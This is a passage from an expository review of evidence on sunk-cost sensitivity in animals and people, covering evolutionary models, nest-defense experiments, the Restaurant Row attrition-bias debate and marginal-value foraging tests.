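A hypothetical animal must survive 100 days before it can breed. Predators are equally likely to be common or rare for the whole period, and the animal cannot tell which. A bold animal eats more, and has a 99 percent chance of surviving each day if predators are rare but only 60 percent if they are common. For a cautious animal, the chances are 98 and 80 percent.

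Over a single day, caution is better. The cautious animal has an average survival chance of 89 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for the bold one. But over 100 days, both animals will almost certainly die if predators are common, so behavior matters only if predators are rare. In that case, the bold animal has a 37 percent chance of surviving to breed and the cautious one has 13 percent. The animal should therefore behave as if predators were rare, although they are just as likely to be common. If the number of predators changed independently each day, caution would be better over the whole period too.

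An experimenter who watched this animal for one day would think it reckless. An animal that seems to persist too long in a single trial could be misjudged in the same way, but someone would have to show that its persistence benefits it over many trials in the wild.

### Persistence as a defense against temptation

Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Honoring Sunk Costs*, suggest that persistence evolved in people because they are tempted to abandon good projects for immediate rewards.

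Suppose a farmer has cleared and planted a field. The harvest will be worth 20, minus 8 for the remaining work, so continuing is worth 12. She then sees an opportunity worth 10 that she can take only by abandoning the field. She should continue, but the harvest is far off, so she discounts the value of continuing by a quarter, to 9, and leaves. If the remaining work felt like 6 instead of 8, continuing would seem worth three quarters of 14, or 10.5, and she would stay.

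Eswaran and Neary show that selection would favor people who somewhat underestimate the remaining work. Underestimating it too much would make them work too hard and refuse opportunities they should take. Their argument assumes that evolution cannot make people more patient instead, because other pressures determine how strongly they discount the future.

The model explains over-persistence better than it explains sunk-cost sensitivity, because it does not show that people should persist more after spending more. The farmer has paid for clearing the field whether she stays or leaves, so that cost cancels out of her decision. It can matter indirectly, because a larger investment makes the field more productive and changes how much underestimation is best. In Eswaran and Neary's calculated example, the best amount by which to underestimate the remaining work rises with the initial investment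 at first, then falls once the investment becomes large.

Eswaran and Neary also propose that people who produce something benefit from underestimating what it takes to defend it, because they then fight harder to keep it. They cite evidence that animals defend their territories in a similar way. But an animal may fight hard for a territory because the territory is valuable or familiar, not because of the work the animal put into it.

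### A fallacy that speeds adaptation

Höffler (2005), in *Why humans care about sunk costs while animals don't*, considers whether the sunk-cost fallacy could help by making mistakes more harmful. In this model, an individual makes a decision, learns more about its situation, and can then adjust or commit the fallacy by sticking to its first decision regardless. The fallacy, which Höffler compares to "self-punishment", lowers the individual's payoff but speeds adaptation, because bad first decisions become less successful and die out faster.

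Suppose offspring inherit their parent's first choice. An animal that chooses correctly leaves six offspring. One that chooses wrongly leaves four if it adjusts and one if it sticks to its choice. If two populations each begin with 50 animals that choose correctly and 50 that choose wrongly, the next generation looks like this:

| Population | Choose correctly | Choose wrongly | Total | Share correct |
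|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts after a mistake | 300 | 200 | 500 | 60% |
| Sticks to its first choice | 300 | 50 | 350 | 86% |

The population that commits the fallacy has adapted faster, but only because its members that chose wrongly left fewer offspring. It has no more animals that choose correctly than the other population does, and it has fewer animals in total. Höffler proves that in a biological population the fallacy reduces both long-run growth and population size at every point in time, so animals never benefit from it in this model.

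Sunk-cost bias might benefit risk-averse people, who would give up some of their average payoff to avoid very bad outcomes. If a wrong first decision occasionally leads to disaster, learning to avoid it sooner may be worth a lower average payoff. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* similarly suggests that the bias may help individuals learn.

Höffler tried to explain why people commit the fallacy and animals do not. If Redish and colleagues are right that mice and rats also honor sunk costs, faster adaptation cannot be the reason, at least in this model.

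### Prediction or excuse?

Fawcett and colleagues describe their method as a form of reverse engineering. They start with a puzzling bias and look for the simplest realistic environment in which it would be useful. This can show that the bias might have evolved because it was useful. But they chose the model to produce the bias, so the bias cannot count as evidence for the model.

*State-dependent choice and ecological rationality* (Nevai, Waite and Passino, 2007) illustrates the problem. The researchers added food to the hoards of gray jays, and the birds tended to become more willing to accept danger for a larger reward. The researchers had some reason to expect birds with more food to be more cautious. They wrote that the result "demands an adaptive, state-based explanation" and adapted a model to provide one. If the jays had become more cautious, an adaptive explanation would have been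 even easier to find.

One of the main developers of these models has expressed doubts about a related field, research on whether animals prefer fixed or variable rewards. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) calls attempts to link these preferences to each species' ecology "not convincing".

The view does make new predictions. Fawcett and colleagues expect many biases to be stronger in animals whose food supply fluctuates sharply, such as specialist fruit and nectar eaters, than in grazers with a steady supply. Honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals respond to a change in reward as the 2013 model predicts, but goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens and pigeons do not. As nectar eaters, the bees fit the prediction about food supply, but closely related species may also behave alike because they inherited similar brains and hormones.

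Grasshoppers are a harder case because they eat plants, yet they prefer food sources they learned about while hungry, as starlings do. Drought may make their food supply unreliable, but the prediction is useful only if researchers measure how much each species' food fluctuates before they test its preferences.

Higginson and colleagues propose a test of whether animals use their reserves as a memory. Hormones such as ghrelin and leptin help control feeding, so an experimenter could use them to make an animal respond as if its reserves were low without changing its experience of finding food. If the hormones did not affect how it foraged, the animal would probably be relying on a memory of past success instead. The test would show which cue the animal uses, but not whether using it is a good rule in the wild.

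Researchers could test that more directly in the field by recording wild starlings' weight and food intake over several years, along with what each food source provided. They could then calculate how well the birds would survive with and without hunger affecting what they learned. If birds that ignored past hunger would survive better, even after accounting for any disadvantages of ignoring it, the preference would not be a good rule for starlings in that environment.

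Experimental evolution could test whether such environments produce the preference. Fawcett and colleagues suggest using fruit flies or nematode worms, which reproduce quickly. One set of populations could live where food alternates slowly between rich and poor and the best source changes with it. Another set could live where hunger is unrelated to which source is best, and where preferring sources learned about while hungry reduces survival. After many generations, the preference should be stronger in the first set. If no difference evolved despite enough genetic variation for one, that would be strong evidence against the 2012 model.

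## Do parents defend older offspring because of past care or future value?

Many birds and fish defend their young more fiercely as the young get older. This pattern alone cannot settle the dispute between Trivers and his critics, because past care and the brood's prospects usually rise together.

Suppose a nest has a 95 percent chance of surviving each day, and the young must stay in it for 20 days. At the start, the nest's chance of success is 0.95^20, or 0.36, so a parent with four young can expect 1.4 of them to survive to leave the nest. With five days left, the chance is 0.95^5, or 0.77, and the parent can expect 3.1 to survive. It should take greater risks for the older brood even if it ignores the 15 days of work it has already done.

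Older offspring also need less further care. Coleman, Gross and Sargent (1985), in *Parental investment decision rules*, give the example of an offspring that needs 100 units of food to become independent. A parent that has supplied 75 units needs to find only 25 more, but would need to find 100 if it started again. As the breeding season passes, the parent has less time to raise a replacement brood. Older nestlings may also be easier for predators to find.

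### Two parents and one brood

Comparing a brood's mother and father can hold the brood's value constant. Weatherhead (1979), in *Do Savannah Sparrows Commit the Concorde Fallacy?*, made this comparison at 20 nests near the coast of Hudson Bay. In each of 169 trials, an observer walked up to a nest, knelt within a meter of it, and recorded how close each parent came and how many alarm calls it gave.

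Females called more than males at every stage and nearly always came closer. They had also done more of the work, including almost all the sitting on eggs and young. Males began to respond consistently about 15 or 16 days after the first egg was laid, around when the eggs hatched and the males started bringing food. Weatherhead concluded that each sex defended the nest according to what it had already invested.

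Defending offspring according to past investment need not be a mistake. Weatherhead suggested that in the far north, where the weather and a small bird's chances of surviving migration are so unpredictable, past investment may be a parent's most reliable guide to what it can still gain.

The females may also have had fewer future broods to lose. Observers saw 22 of 39 banded males again the next year, but only 8 of 25 females. If females did die more often, they should have taken more risks for the current brood. Weatherhead thought that females were just harder to spot, and noted that a shortage of females should have left many males without mates. Searchers found nests in all but 5 of 65 territories. This is evidence against a large difference in survival, but a small one could still have contributed. Females also spent more time on the nest, so they were more likely to be nearby when the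 observer arrived.

### Changing the eggs

Experimenters can vary a brood's value directly by adding or removing eggs. Robertson and Biermann (1979), in *Parental investment strategies determined by expected benefits*, adjusted 43 red-winged blackbird nests to hold one to five eggs each. They wrapped a rubber snake around the plants supporting each nest, with its head in the nest cup, and scored the female's aggression. They concluded that defense depended on expected benefits, not past investment.

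Robertson and Biermann's experiment supports the conclusion that the number of young matters, but it couldn't test whether past care matters too, because they chose females that had made similar investments. Coleman and colleagues also object that larger clutches take more effort to incubate. If so, females with more eggs had more to gain but had also invested more.

Weatherhead (1982), in *Risk taking by red-winged blackbirds and the Concorde fallacy*, tried the reverse, varying past care while keeping the brood the same. Females normally incubate for 11 or 12 days. Weatherhead swapped clutches of equal size between nests started four to eight days apart, so some females incubated for only 6 days and others for as many as 17. When the nestlings were 6 to 11 days old, the females that had incubated longer defended them more on only one of two measures.

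This is weak evidence for an effect of past care, and it can be explained without sunk-cost sensitivity. A female that has been at her nest longer normally has older young, and Weatherhead suggested that females use the time they have invested to judge the age of their brood, much as Dawkins proposed for the wasps and their katydids. The swaps broke the usual link between time invested and brood age. But a nestling's size and feathers also show its age, so it is unclear why a female would need to rely on time spent.

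The time of season could also have contributed. In each pair of nests, the female that had started earlier received the younger eggs, so she incubated longer and her chicks hatched later in the season, when she had less time to nest again.

### Three groups of sunfish

Sargent and Gross proposed an experiment that varies past care and expected benefits separately, and Coleman and colleagues carried it out with bluegill sunfish in an Ontario lake. Only male bluegill care for the young. They fan water over the eggs for two or three days until the eggs hatch, then guard the young for another three or four. A male fans a large brood more than a small one, but guarding takes about the same effort whatever the brood's size.

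A male therefore does less work if an experimenter removes half the eggs before most of the fanning than if the experimenter waits until the eggs have hatched, when the male has already fanned a full brood. Coleman and colleagues randomly assigned 50 nests to three groups. On the sixth day, they moved a model of a bluegill, which eats other bluegills' young, around the edge of each nest for 30 seconds and counted how often the male bit it. They tested each male twice.

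| Group | Half the brood removed | Brood at test | Past care | Typical bites in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (7 nests) | Day 1 | Small | Less | 3 |
| Late (25 nests) | Day 5 | Small | More | 8 |
| Control (18 nests) | Never | Large | More | 15 |

(Coleman and colleagues analyzed the logarithm of the number of bites plus one. The average scores were 0.58, 0.96 and 1.20, which correspond to the bites in the table.)

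The late group's level of defense fell between those of the early and control groups and differed significantly from both. If only brood size mattered, the early and late groups should have defended equally, and if only past care mattered, the late and control groups should have defended equally. Coleman and colleagues concluded that males take account of both brood size and past care.

This is the best evidence from nest defense that past investment matters when brood size is equal. But the comparison between the early and late groups depends on only seven early males. The late males had also lost half their young one day before the test, and the early males five days before. If males judge brood size partly from memory, the late males might have defended their broods as if they were still large. The late group would then fall between the others even if past care had no effect. A longer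 gap before the test would help rule this out, but male bluegill stop guarding within days.

The experiment also doesn't show why past care matters. Coleman and colleagues explain the result by Williams' principle, since extra fanning may reduce the number of broods a male can raise later, leaving him less to lose by defending the current one. The Concorde fallacy would produce the same ranking. Coleman and colleagues reject that explanation because they assume that selection cannot favor such a mistake, but their results don't exclude it.

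Coleman and colleagues' explanation requires the extra fanning to have harmed the males' future reproduction, which nobody measured. In the related pumpkinseed sunfish, males lose 9 percent of their weight while caring for eggs and young, and about three quarters of that loss occurs during fanning. In this experiment, though, the early males were not significantly heavier for their length than the others. Coleman and colleagues may have missed a real loss of energy, because they had not weighed the fish at the start and, as they point out, a fish can retain water as it loses energy.

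The design needs a correction if the parents being compared have young of different ages. *Parental investment decision rules* avoids the problem by testing all the males on the same day. *Current versus future reproduction* (2003) describes an experiment on nest desertion by mallards that used nine years of nest records to account for the better survival prospects of older eggs. Without such a correction, leaving the same number of eggs in both nests would give the parent of the older clutch more to lose. With the survival rates in the earlier example, ten new eggs would yield an average of 3.6 ducklings, the same as between four and five eggs with five days left.

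### Do observers make parents bolder?

Many researchers have measured defense by visiting the same nests repeatedly. Knight and Temple (1986), in *Why Does Intensity of Avian Nest Defense Increase During the Nesting Cycle?*, argued that these visits could produce much of the increase. Each time, the bird calls or attacks and the intruder leaves without harming anything, so the bird may learn that its defense works and that this intruder is not very dangerous.

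Knight and Temple studied American robins and red-winged blackbirds in Madison, Wisconsin. They visited some nests every three days and others only once, at different stages. Defense generally rose at the nests they visited repeatedly, but at the nests they visited once, only one of 14 measures of defense increased significantly with nest age. When the nestlings were 9 to 12 days old, parents at the repeatedly visited nests dived at or struck the intruder 1,244 times, compared with 21 times at the nests visited once.

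Coleman (1987), in *Does Experience with Predators Affect Parental Investment?*, replied that selection should not favor a fiercer defense after a moderate one has driven a predator away, because the fiercer defense demands more of the parent and achieves the same result. Coleman suggested that a bird might instead take the predator's return as a sign that its earlier defense had failed.

In *Response to R. M. Coleman*, Knight and Temple (1987) answered that a bird holds back at first because it doesn't know how dangerous the intruder is, and defends more once it has learned that the risk is small. This reply is convincing. Such a bird would be forward-looking, because its experience has changed the danger it expects from the next attack.

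Knight and Temple also tested whether birds defend their nests more fiercely out of frustration when a predator will not leave. Defense did not increase during a three-minute visit at six blackbird nests. The sample was very small, and Coleman's suggestion concerned predators that return rather than predators that stay.

A much larger set of observations suggests that repeated visits explain only part of the increase in aggression. In *A Classic Question Revisited in Red-winged Blackbirds*, Shew, van der Merwe and colleagues (2016) analyzed 4,518 visits to 1,330 nests in Illinois. The age of the nest predicted both parents' aggression better than the number of visits or the date the nest was started. Age also had an effect on first visits, before the birds could have learned from earlier ones. An increase of one standard deviation in nest age roughly doubled a male's odds of a higher aggression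 score and raised a female's by about three quarters.

Males became more aggressive with repeated visits, so Knight and Temple were probably right about part of the pattern. But their single-visit group had only seven blackbird nests at each stage, so they could easily have missed an effect of age. Shew and colleagues also list several experiments with other birds that found no conclusive support for Knight and Temple's explanation.

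Shew and colleagues interpret the effect of nest age as a response to the rising value of the young. But nest age is an equally good measure of the care the parents have already given, so even data from 1,330 nests cannot separate the two explanations without an experiment that changes either past care or the value of the young while holding the other constant.

Knight and Temple's objection about repeated visits is less damaging to comparisons that try to separate past care from future value. Both sparrow parents at a nest met the observer equally often, so repeated visits don't readily explain why females defended more. Coleman and colleagues tested every sunfish twice on the same day, whichever group it was in.

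### What past care could tell a parent

Other evidence suggests that parents respond to the present value of the brood. In merlins, a small falcon, Shew and colleagues report that females defended larger broods more strongly after an experimenter changed the number of young, while the original clutch size seemed less important. Coleman and colleagues cite several fish, including a cichlid, in which parents with larger broods gave more care, although those studies did not test past care separately. Herring gulls defend their chicks most fiercely during the first ten days after hatching, when the chicks are most likely to die. The parents' total investment keeps growing after that, so it cannot be the main control on their defense.

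The gulls also show that a forward-looking parent should consider how much a little more defense would save, which the brood's total value only partly indicates. *Dabbling Ducks Increase Nest Defense* (2013) describes hens that took fewer breaks from incubation and lengthened their incubation by more than 200 minutes after a predator had eaten some of their eggs. The researchers thought this contradicted the idea that parents invest according to expected benefits, because the hens had fewer eggs left to hatch.

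But suppose that sitting longer raises each egg's chance of survival by 5 percentage points in normal conditions, and by 20 once a predator has found the nest. Sitting longer would save an average of 0.4 eggs in a clutch of eight before the attack and one in a clutch of five afterwards. A hen that cared only about the future could reasonably sit longer for the smaller clutch. Her past investment is almost the same just before and just after the attack, so her change in behavior is not evidence of sunk-cost sensitivity.

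That leaves the blackbirds and the sunfish, which seemed to respond to past care when brood size was equal. The blackbirds could have used the time they spent incubating as a clue to their chicks' age. It is harder to see what a sunfish could learn about his brood from the care he had given. Guarding does not bring young fish closer to independence. Fanning might improve the eggs' chances, but Coleman and colleagues note that each egg in the early group may have received more fanning. Males in that group should then have defended their broods slightly more than the other males with small broods did, but they defended them less.

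Past care could still have reflected the male's own condition, as Williams' principle requires, but evidence from birds gives some reason to doubt that care usually affects a parent much. Across many experiments, parents with artificially enlarged broods survived only slightly less well, and birds that naturally laid more eggs tended to survive better. A few days of extra work might therefore change a parent's future very little. Care may harm parents in other ways, however. Bluegill damage their fins and lose scales while caring for young, which exposes them to infection.

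Past care affected how sunfish defended their broods, but this does not by itself prove that the parents' prospects for future reproduction had changed. A better test would use parents that will have no later broods, such as fish that breed only once. Coleman and colleagues expect these parents to ignore past care, because it can no longer affect their future reproduction. If how strongly they defended equally valuable broods still depended on how much care they had already given, Williams' principle could not explain it.

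## Is the waiting-time effect real or produced by selection among trials?

In the sunfish experiment, Coleman and colleagues randomly chose which males would do more fanning, whereas animals in Restaurant Row choose which delays to accept and when to leave. Ott and colleagues argue that the resulting selection, or attrition bias, could by itself explain why mice, rats and people seem less likely to quit the longer they have waited.

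### How selection can look like a sunk-cost effect

Suppose a mouse is keen on banana pellets on half of its visits and lukewarm on the other half. When it is keen, it accepts any offer and never quits. When it is lukewarm, it accepts a delay of 15 seconds but refuses one of 25, and it quits 40 percent of the offers it has accepted, always in the last 10 seconds. The experimenter cannot see how keen the mouse is, and compares visits on which it has 10 seconds left. If the mouse receives each offer 100 times, the results look like this:

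| Offer | Already waited | Visits still under way | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 50 keen, 50 lukewarm | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 50 keen | 50 of 50 (100%) |

The mouse accepts some 15-second offers when it only mildly wants the food, and these visits lower the completion rate for 15-second offers. It refuses 25-second offers when its interest is that low, so the 25-second offers it accepts include no such visits. As a result, the mouse seems more committed after the longer wait, even though it never takes account of the time it has spent.

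Lukewarm visits can also drop out after the mouse has accepted. Suppose it now accepts every offer, but on lukewarm visits it has a 40 percent chance of quitting in each 10 seconds of waiting. With 10 seconds left, the experimenter would find:

| Offer | Already waited | Visits still under way | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0 seconds | 50 keen, 50 lukewarm | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 50 keen, 30 lukewarm | 85% |
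| 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 50 keen, 18 lukewarm | 89% |

The false effect is smaller, but it remains, because a longer wait gives the mouse more time to quit on its lukewarm visits.

Both examples assume that the mouse's keenness lasts throughout a visit. If it changed completely from one second to the next, we couldn't use the fact that a mouse had stayed so far to predict whether it would stay longer. Ott and colleagues' claim that any fluctuation over time is enough to create the effect is therefore too broad. But hunger and a liking for banana probably last longer than a second.

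### A simulated animal that ignores time spent

Real animals are not simply keen or lukewarm, so Ott and colleagues simulated one whose willingness to wait varies continuously. Willingness to wait is the longest delay the animal would accept at a given moment. The animal accepts an offer if its willingness is greater than the delay, and then follows these rules, with all quantities in seconds:

starting willingness = 18 + a random amount (standard deviation 5)

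willingness one second later = present willingness + a random amount (standard deviation 3)

quit if willingness < time remaining

Suppose the animal accepts a 15-second offer and has waited 5 seconds. If its willingness to wait is now 12 seconds, it stays, because only 10 seconds remain. If its willingness has fallen to 9 seconds, it leaves. It compares its willingness with the time remaining, not with the time it has already waited.

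The animal accepts a 15-second offer unless its starting willingness is at least 3 seconds below average, but accepts a 25-second offer only when its willingness is more than 7 seconds above average. Starting willingness therefore averages about 20 seconds on the 15-second offers it accepts and 27 on the 25-second offers. If willingness then stayed constant, with 10 seconds left it would exceed the remaining wait by about 10 seconds on the 15-second offers and 17 on the 25-second offers. The random changes add to this difference because visits on which willingness falls tend to end early.

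Ott and colleagues chose these numbers so that the simulated animal would accept and refuse offers roughly as real animals do. Over a million simulated visits, it was more likely to finish a wait with the same time left if it had already waited longer, just as the mice, rats and people were. When it quit, it usually did so early in the wait, as real animals do. The apparent effect of past waiting grew as the wait went on, though somewhat less than in the real data.

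The argument does not depend heavily on the details of the model. An animal with a constant willingness to wait would never quit an offer it had accepted, since the time remaining only gets shorter. Real animals sometimes quit even though they learn nothing new about the offer, so their willingness must vary. If that variation lasts for more than a moment, some selection will follow. It is still uncertain whether selection accounts for the whole effect.

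Research on basketball shows that an apparent sunk-cost effect might be at least partly due to other factors. Teams gave early draft picks more playing time than later picks with similar statistics. Ott and colleagues report that this effect shrank greatly, but did not disappear, when researchers accounted for factors such as performance and injuries.

Selection can also explain why time in the offer zone has no effect. Lingering there does not shorten the wait for food, and it need not remove visits in which the animal is less willing to wait from the sample. Redish and colleagues accept that the model could explain the difference between the zones, because willingness starts to drift and the countdown starts to fall only in the wait zone. In mazes without an offer zone, past waiting matters only after a short delay. Selection could produce this delay too, since animals seldom quit in the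 first few seconds and few visits have dropped out by then.

### The reply

In *Sunk cost sensitivity in mice, rats, and humans on the Restaurant Row*, Redish, Sweis and colleagues (2021) rejected the model outright after simulating it under the conditions of several earlier experiments. In their 2022 paper, Redish and colleagues agreed that the model produces the pattern, but argued that attrition is not the reason and that the model does not fit real animals.

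The selection model also reproduced the finding that past waiting matters mainly while the time remaining is above the animal's threshold. An animal willing to wait 18 seconds on average is most likely to quit while more than 18 seconds remain, so selection has its greatest effect there too. The pattern therefore does not favor either explanation.

Redish and colleagues then changed the model so that the simulated animal accepted every offer. This reduced attrition but did not eliminate it, and the apparent sunk-cost effect was at least as strong as before. They concluded that something other than attrition must be producing the effect.

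That conclusion does not follow, because the animal can still quit. Making it accept every offer mostly delays the selection briefly. An animal with a willingness of 18 seconds now accepts a 25-second offer, but usually leaves a second later, when 24 seconds remain. With Ott and colleagues' numbers, more than four in five visits with a 25-second offer would end at the first check. This may even make the effect look larger, because Redish and colleagues measure it against the completion rate on entry, which now includes all the visits that are about to end.

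Redish and colleagues also tried 36 combinations of the model's two standard deviations. Attrition depended mainly on how much starting willingness varied, while the apparent sunk-cost effect depended more on how much willingness changed during the wait. Attrition and the effect had no linear relationship across the combinations, so the researchers concluded that attrition is neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect.

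However, their measure of attrition includes only starting willingness. Ott and colleagues also describe selection on changes in willingness during the wait, and larger changes should make that selection stronger. In nine of the 36 combinations, willingness did not change during the wait, so the simulated animal never quit an offer it had accepted, and no effect could appear however much its starting willingness varied.

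The comparison with individual animals is more damaging to the model. Redish and colleagues used the offers each animal accepted and refused to estimate how much its starting willingness varied. They then checked whether the model could reproduce both the effect of past waiting and how sharply the chance of finishing, measured on entry, fell as the delay got longer. The model could not reproduce both in any group of mice or rats. For the mice, and for rats without an offer zone, it could match the effect of past waiting only by getting the effect of delay badly wrong. For the two groups of rats with both zones, it got both effects wrong.

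The model is therefore too simple to describe these animals, but Ott and colleagues had not claimed that it fully explained the animals' waiting. The poor fit does not rule out selection. If willingness drifted at different rates in different animals, or tended to return to its usual level, the animals would still quit low-willingness visits first. Redish and colleagues also did not test whether adding an effect of time spent would improve the model's fit. Without that comparison, the poor fit is evidence only against this description of how willingness varies and does not support sunk-cost sensitivity.

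A more recent result is easier to explain by selection. Durand-de Cuttoli and colleagues found that past waiting had a stronger effect on females with the added RNA than on males with it, but those females also quit more often. This combination is surprising if the effect reflects a mouse's reluctance to quit, but selection should produce it, because more quitting removes more of the visits in which the mouse was less willing to wait. Past waiting had no detectable effect when the longest offer was 15 seconds, which is consistent with both explanations because the mice then had fewer offers worth quitting.

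### A disagreement about definition

Redish and colleagues identify two causes of the effect in the model other than attrition. First, the quitting threshold falls by one second every second, so it moves further below the animal's starting willingness. Second, willingness can drift upward without limit. Both make the animal less likely to quit as time passes, which Redish and colleagues call the "literal definition" of sensitivity to sunk costs.

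Changing the simulation's rules tested whether selection among trials produced the waiting-time effect. Fixing the threshold at the original offer weakened the effect, and also preventing willingness from rising eliminated it. Making the threshold rise by one second every second reversed the effect, so the simulated animal became more likely to quit the longer it had waited.

But the quitting threshold in this model is the time remaining, so it falls by one second every second as the food gets closer. An animal whose threshold stayed at 25 would behave as if it had 25 seconds left when it had only one. Holding the threshold constant therefore removes the animal's response to the time remaining as well as any connection with the time already waited.

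Suppose the simulated animal has 10 seconds left on each of two visits, and its willingness is 14 on both. It has already waited 5 seconds on one and 15 on the other. The same rules apply from then on, so both visits are equally likely to end in food. This animal has no sunk-cost sensitivity, if that means choosing differently because of what was already spent when everything ahead is the same.

Redish and colleagues define sunk-cost behavior more broadly, to include any rule that makes quitting less likely as time passes. This definition describes the behavior accurately, but it also applies to forward-looking animals, so meeting it does not show that an animal commits the Concorde fallacy.

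Comparing visits with equal willingness doesn't settle the question, though, because a real sunk-cost effect could work by raising willingness. Ott and colleagues also simulated an animal whose willingness grew by an extra second for every second it waited. Waiting makes this animal more likely to stay, but a comparison of visits with equal willingness and equal time remaining would show no effect of past waiting.

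If an experimenter made both simulated animals wait longer without letting them leave, average willingness would rise only in the second, because waiting itself increases that animal's willingness. Redish and colleagues suggest that this might happen in real animals if they learn to associate the countdown with food and become more motivated as they listen to it.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

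To test whether waiting raises an animal's willingness to keep waiting, an experimenter has to control how long the animal waits. Ott and colleagues propose interrupting the countdown at a random moment and replacing it with a new, randomly chosen delay. For example, the tone might change to the 10-second pitch after a mouse has waited 5 seconds on one visit and 15 seconds on another. In their simulations, past waiting no longer affected the forward-looking animal's response to the new delay, but it did affect the response of the animal whose willingness grew with waiting.

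Ott and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the old delay doesn't influence how the animal evaluates the new one. If the animal's keenness carries over, selection again biases the result. In the first example above, a mouse still waiting after 15 seconds must be keen, whatever delay it hears next.

One remedy would be to prevent the mouse from quitting before the change. After the mouse accepted a tone that means either 15 or 25 seconds, a gate could close behind it for 5 or 15 seconds, chosen at random. When the gate opened, a new tone would signal 10 more seconds. Because no mouse could leave before the gate opened and chance would set how long it stayed closed, the mice would be equally keen on average after short and long waits. If they still quit less often after 15 seconds, selection could not be the reason. A negative result would be less clear, because a mouse might not treat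 time behind a closed gate as its own investment.

Ott and colleagues also suggest offering animals, at random moments during the wait, a smaller reward for giving up. This would show how much the animals value continuing even when they would not have quit on their own. This test, too, would need a gate to keep the least willing animals from leaving before the offer came.

Pattison and colleagues let pigeons switch tasks at various points in a 30-peck requirement. The experimenters decided when the choice appeared, so its timing did not depend on the birds' changing motivation. But the more pecks a bird had made, the fewer it had left, so the experimenters could not vary past work while keeping the remaining work the same.

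As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a revised-offer test with animals. In 2025, Durand-de Cuttoli and colleagues still compared visits with equal time remaining.

The closest experiment tested people. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would do mental arithmetic for "projects" with a 40, 50 or 60 percent chance of paying off. Some projects required only one problem. Others required a second, and participants then saw a new difficulty and chance of success before deciding whether to continue. Their answers to the problems did not affect whether a project succeeded.

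Bogdanov and colleagues tested 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online. Both groups were more willing to do a second problem than a first one with the same difficulty and chance of success. In the laboratory, a typical participant's estimated probability of agreeing rose from about 75 percent for a first problem to 93 percent for a second.

Selection could account for some of this increase. Participants reached the second decision only on projects they had accepted, and Bogdanov and colleagues analyzed only the projects where the participant had solved the first problem correctly. These were probably the moments when participants were most willing to work.

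Participants also had reason to expect more remaining work at the first decision than at the second. Two thirds of the projects required a second problem, but participants did not know which ones when they made their first decision. By the second decision, only one problem remained. Even someone who ignored the work already done would therefore have been more willing to continue than to start.

Bogdanov and colleagues compared easy and hard first problems, which avoids this difficulty because one problem remained in both cases. Participants who had done a hard first problem were more willing to continue than those who had done an easy one, but only if the second problem was also hard. Selection could explain this as well, since someone who has just agreed to one hard problem is more likely to agree to another. To rule out selection, the experimenters could assign the first problem at random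 and not let anyone refuse it.

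## Why a longer stay after a costly journey is not a sunk-cost bias

Random assignment is easier in foraging experiments, where the experimenter can decide how far an animal travels to reach a patch of food. The patch runs down as the animal feeds, and the animal chooses when to leave. Animals generally stay longer when patches are farther apart. A forward-looking animal would also do this, so a longer stay need not be an attempt to make up for the journey.

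### The marginal value theorem

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out how long a forager should stay in each patch to collect food as fast as possible over the long run. According to his marginal value theorem, the forager should leave when its rate of gain in the patch falls to its average rate across the whole environment, including travel time.

Suppose a bird picks berries from identical bushes. After t minutes at a bush, it has collected

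g(t) = A × t / (t + h)

Here A is the number of berries the bush could ever yield, and h is the number of minutes the bird needs to collect half of them. The berries come more and more slowly. If the journey between bushes takes T minutes, each round of feeding and traveling takes t + T minutes, and the bird's long-run rate is

g(t) / (t + T) = A × t / [(t + h) × (t + T)]

The rate is highest when the same fraction turned upside down is lowest. Leaving out A, which doesn't affect the best stay, that fraction is

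(t + h) × (t + T) / t = t + hT/t + h + T

The bird can change only the first two terms, t and hT/t. Their product is always hT, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best stay therefore satisfies t = hT/t, which gives

best stay = √(h × T)

If h is 4, the bird should stay 4 minutes when travel takes 4 minutes and 8 minutes when travel takes 16. With 144 berries on each bush, it would collect 72 berries every 8 minutes in the first case, or 9 a minute, and 96 every 24 minutes in the second, or 4 a minute. The rate of picking at a bush is A × h / (t + h)², which falls to 9 berries a minute after 4 minutes and 4 a minute after 8. In both cases, the bird leaves when this rate equals its average rate including travel, as the theorem requires.

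The bird stays longer because of the next journey, which it can postpone by continuing to feed, and not because of the journey it has already made. If travel between bushes takes 16 minutes, a bird that stays 4 minutes at each bush makes three journeys an hour, while one that stays 8 minutes makes two and a half.

Bateson (2003) describes a field test that Kacelnik published in 1984. Parent starlings collected worms for their chicks from a feeder that released them more and more slowly during each visit. When the feeder was farther from the nest, the birds collected more worms before flying home, close to the number that would deliver food fastest. But the distance stayed the same throughout each session, so a bird that had made a long journey also had a long one ahead, and the experiment could not show which of the two it was responding to.

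### Making the last journey uninformative

An experimenter can separate these explanations by varying the travel times at random. Suppose each trip between bushes takes either 4 or 16 minutes with equal probability. The next trip will take 10 minutes on average, however long the last one took, so the bird should always stay √(4 × 10), or about 6.3 minutes. If it stays longer after long trips, it is either giving weight to the time it has already spent travelling or misjudging what comes next. The same test would work on an artificial forager.

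In nature, a bird's last journey can help it predict how long the next will take. Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues (1990), in *Starlings exploiting patches*, worked out when the bird should use this information. If a headwind slows travel for an hour or two, a bird that has just had a slow journey does well to keep feeding until the wind drops. This works only if conditions change over time, whether or not the bird travels, and tend to persist. If journey length changes only when the bird makes a trip, staying longer cannot help it avoid long trips. It should then base its stay on the average journey length, even if long trips tend to follow one another, as long as it has plenty of time to forage.

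Cuthill and colleagues then tested six wild-caught starlings in cages. Before each visit to the feeder, a bird had to fly back and forth between two perches either 5 or 60 times, chosen at random by a computer. At the feeder, the bird hopped on a perch to earn brief access to food. The first reward took one hop, but five rewards took 28 hops in all and six took 54. The bird could leave at any time, but it then had to complete another trip before feeding again.

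All six birds took more food after long trips, by an average of 0.7 to 0.9 rewards per visit depending on which trips had come before. Those earlier trips had no detectable effect themselves. Chance determined the length of each trip, so the kind of selection that Ott and colleagues describe is not a plausible explanation.

### Recent memory or the cost already paid?

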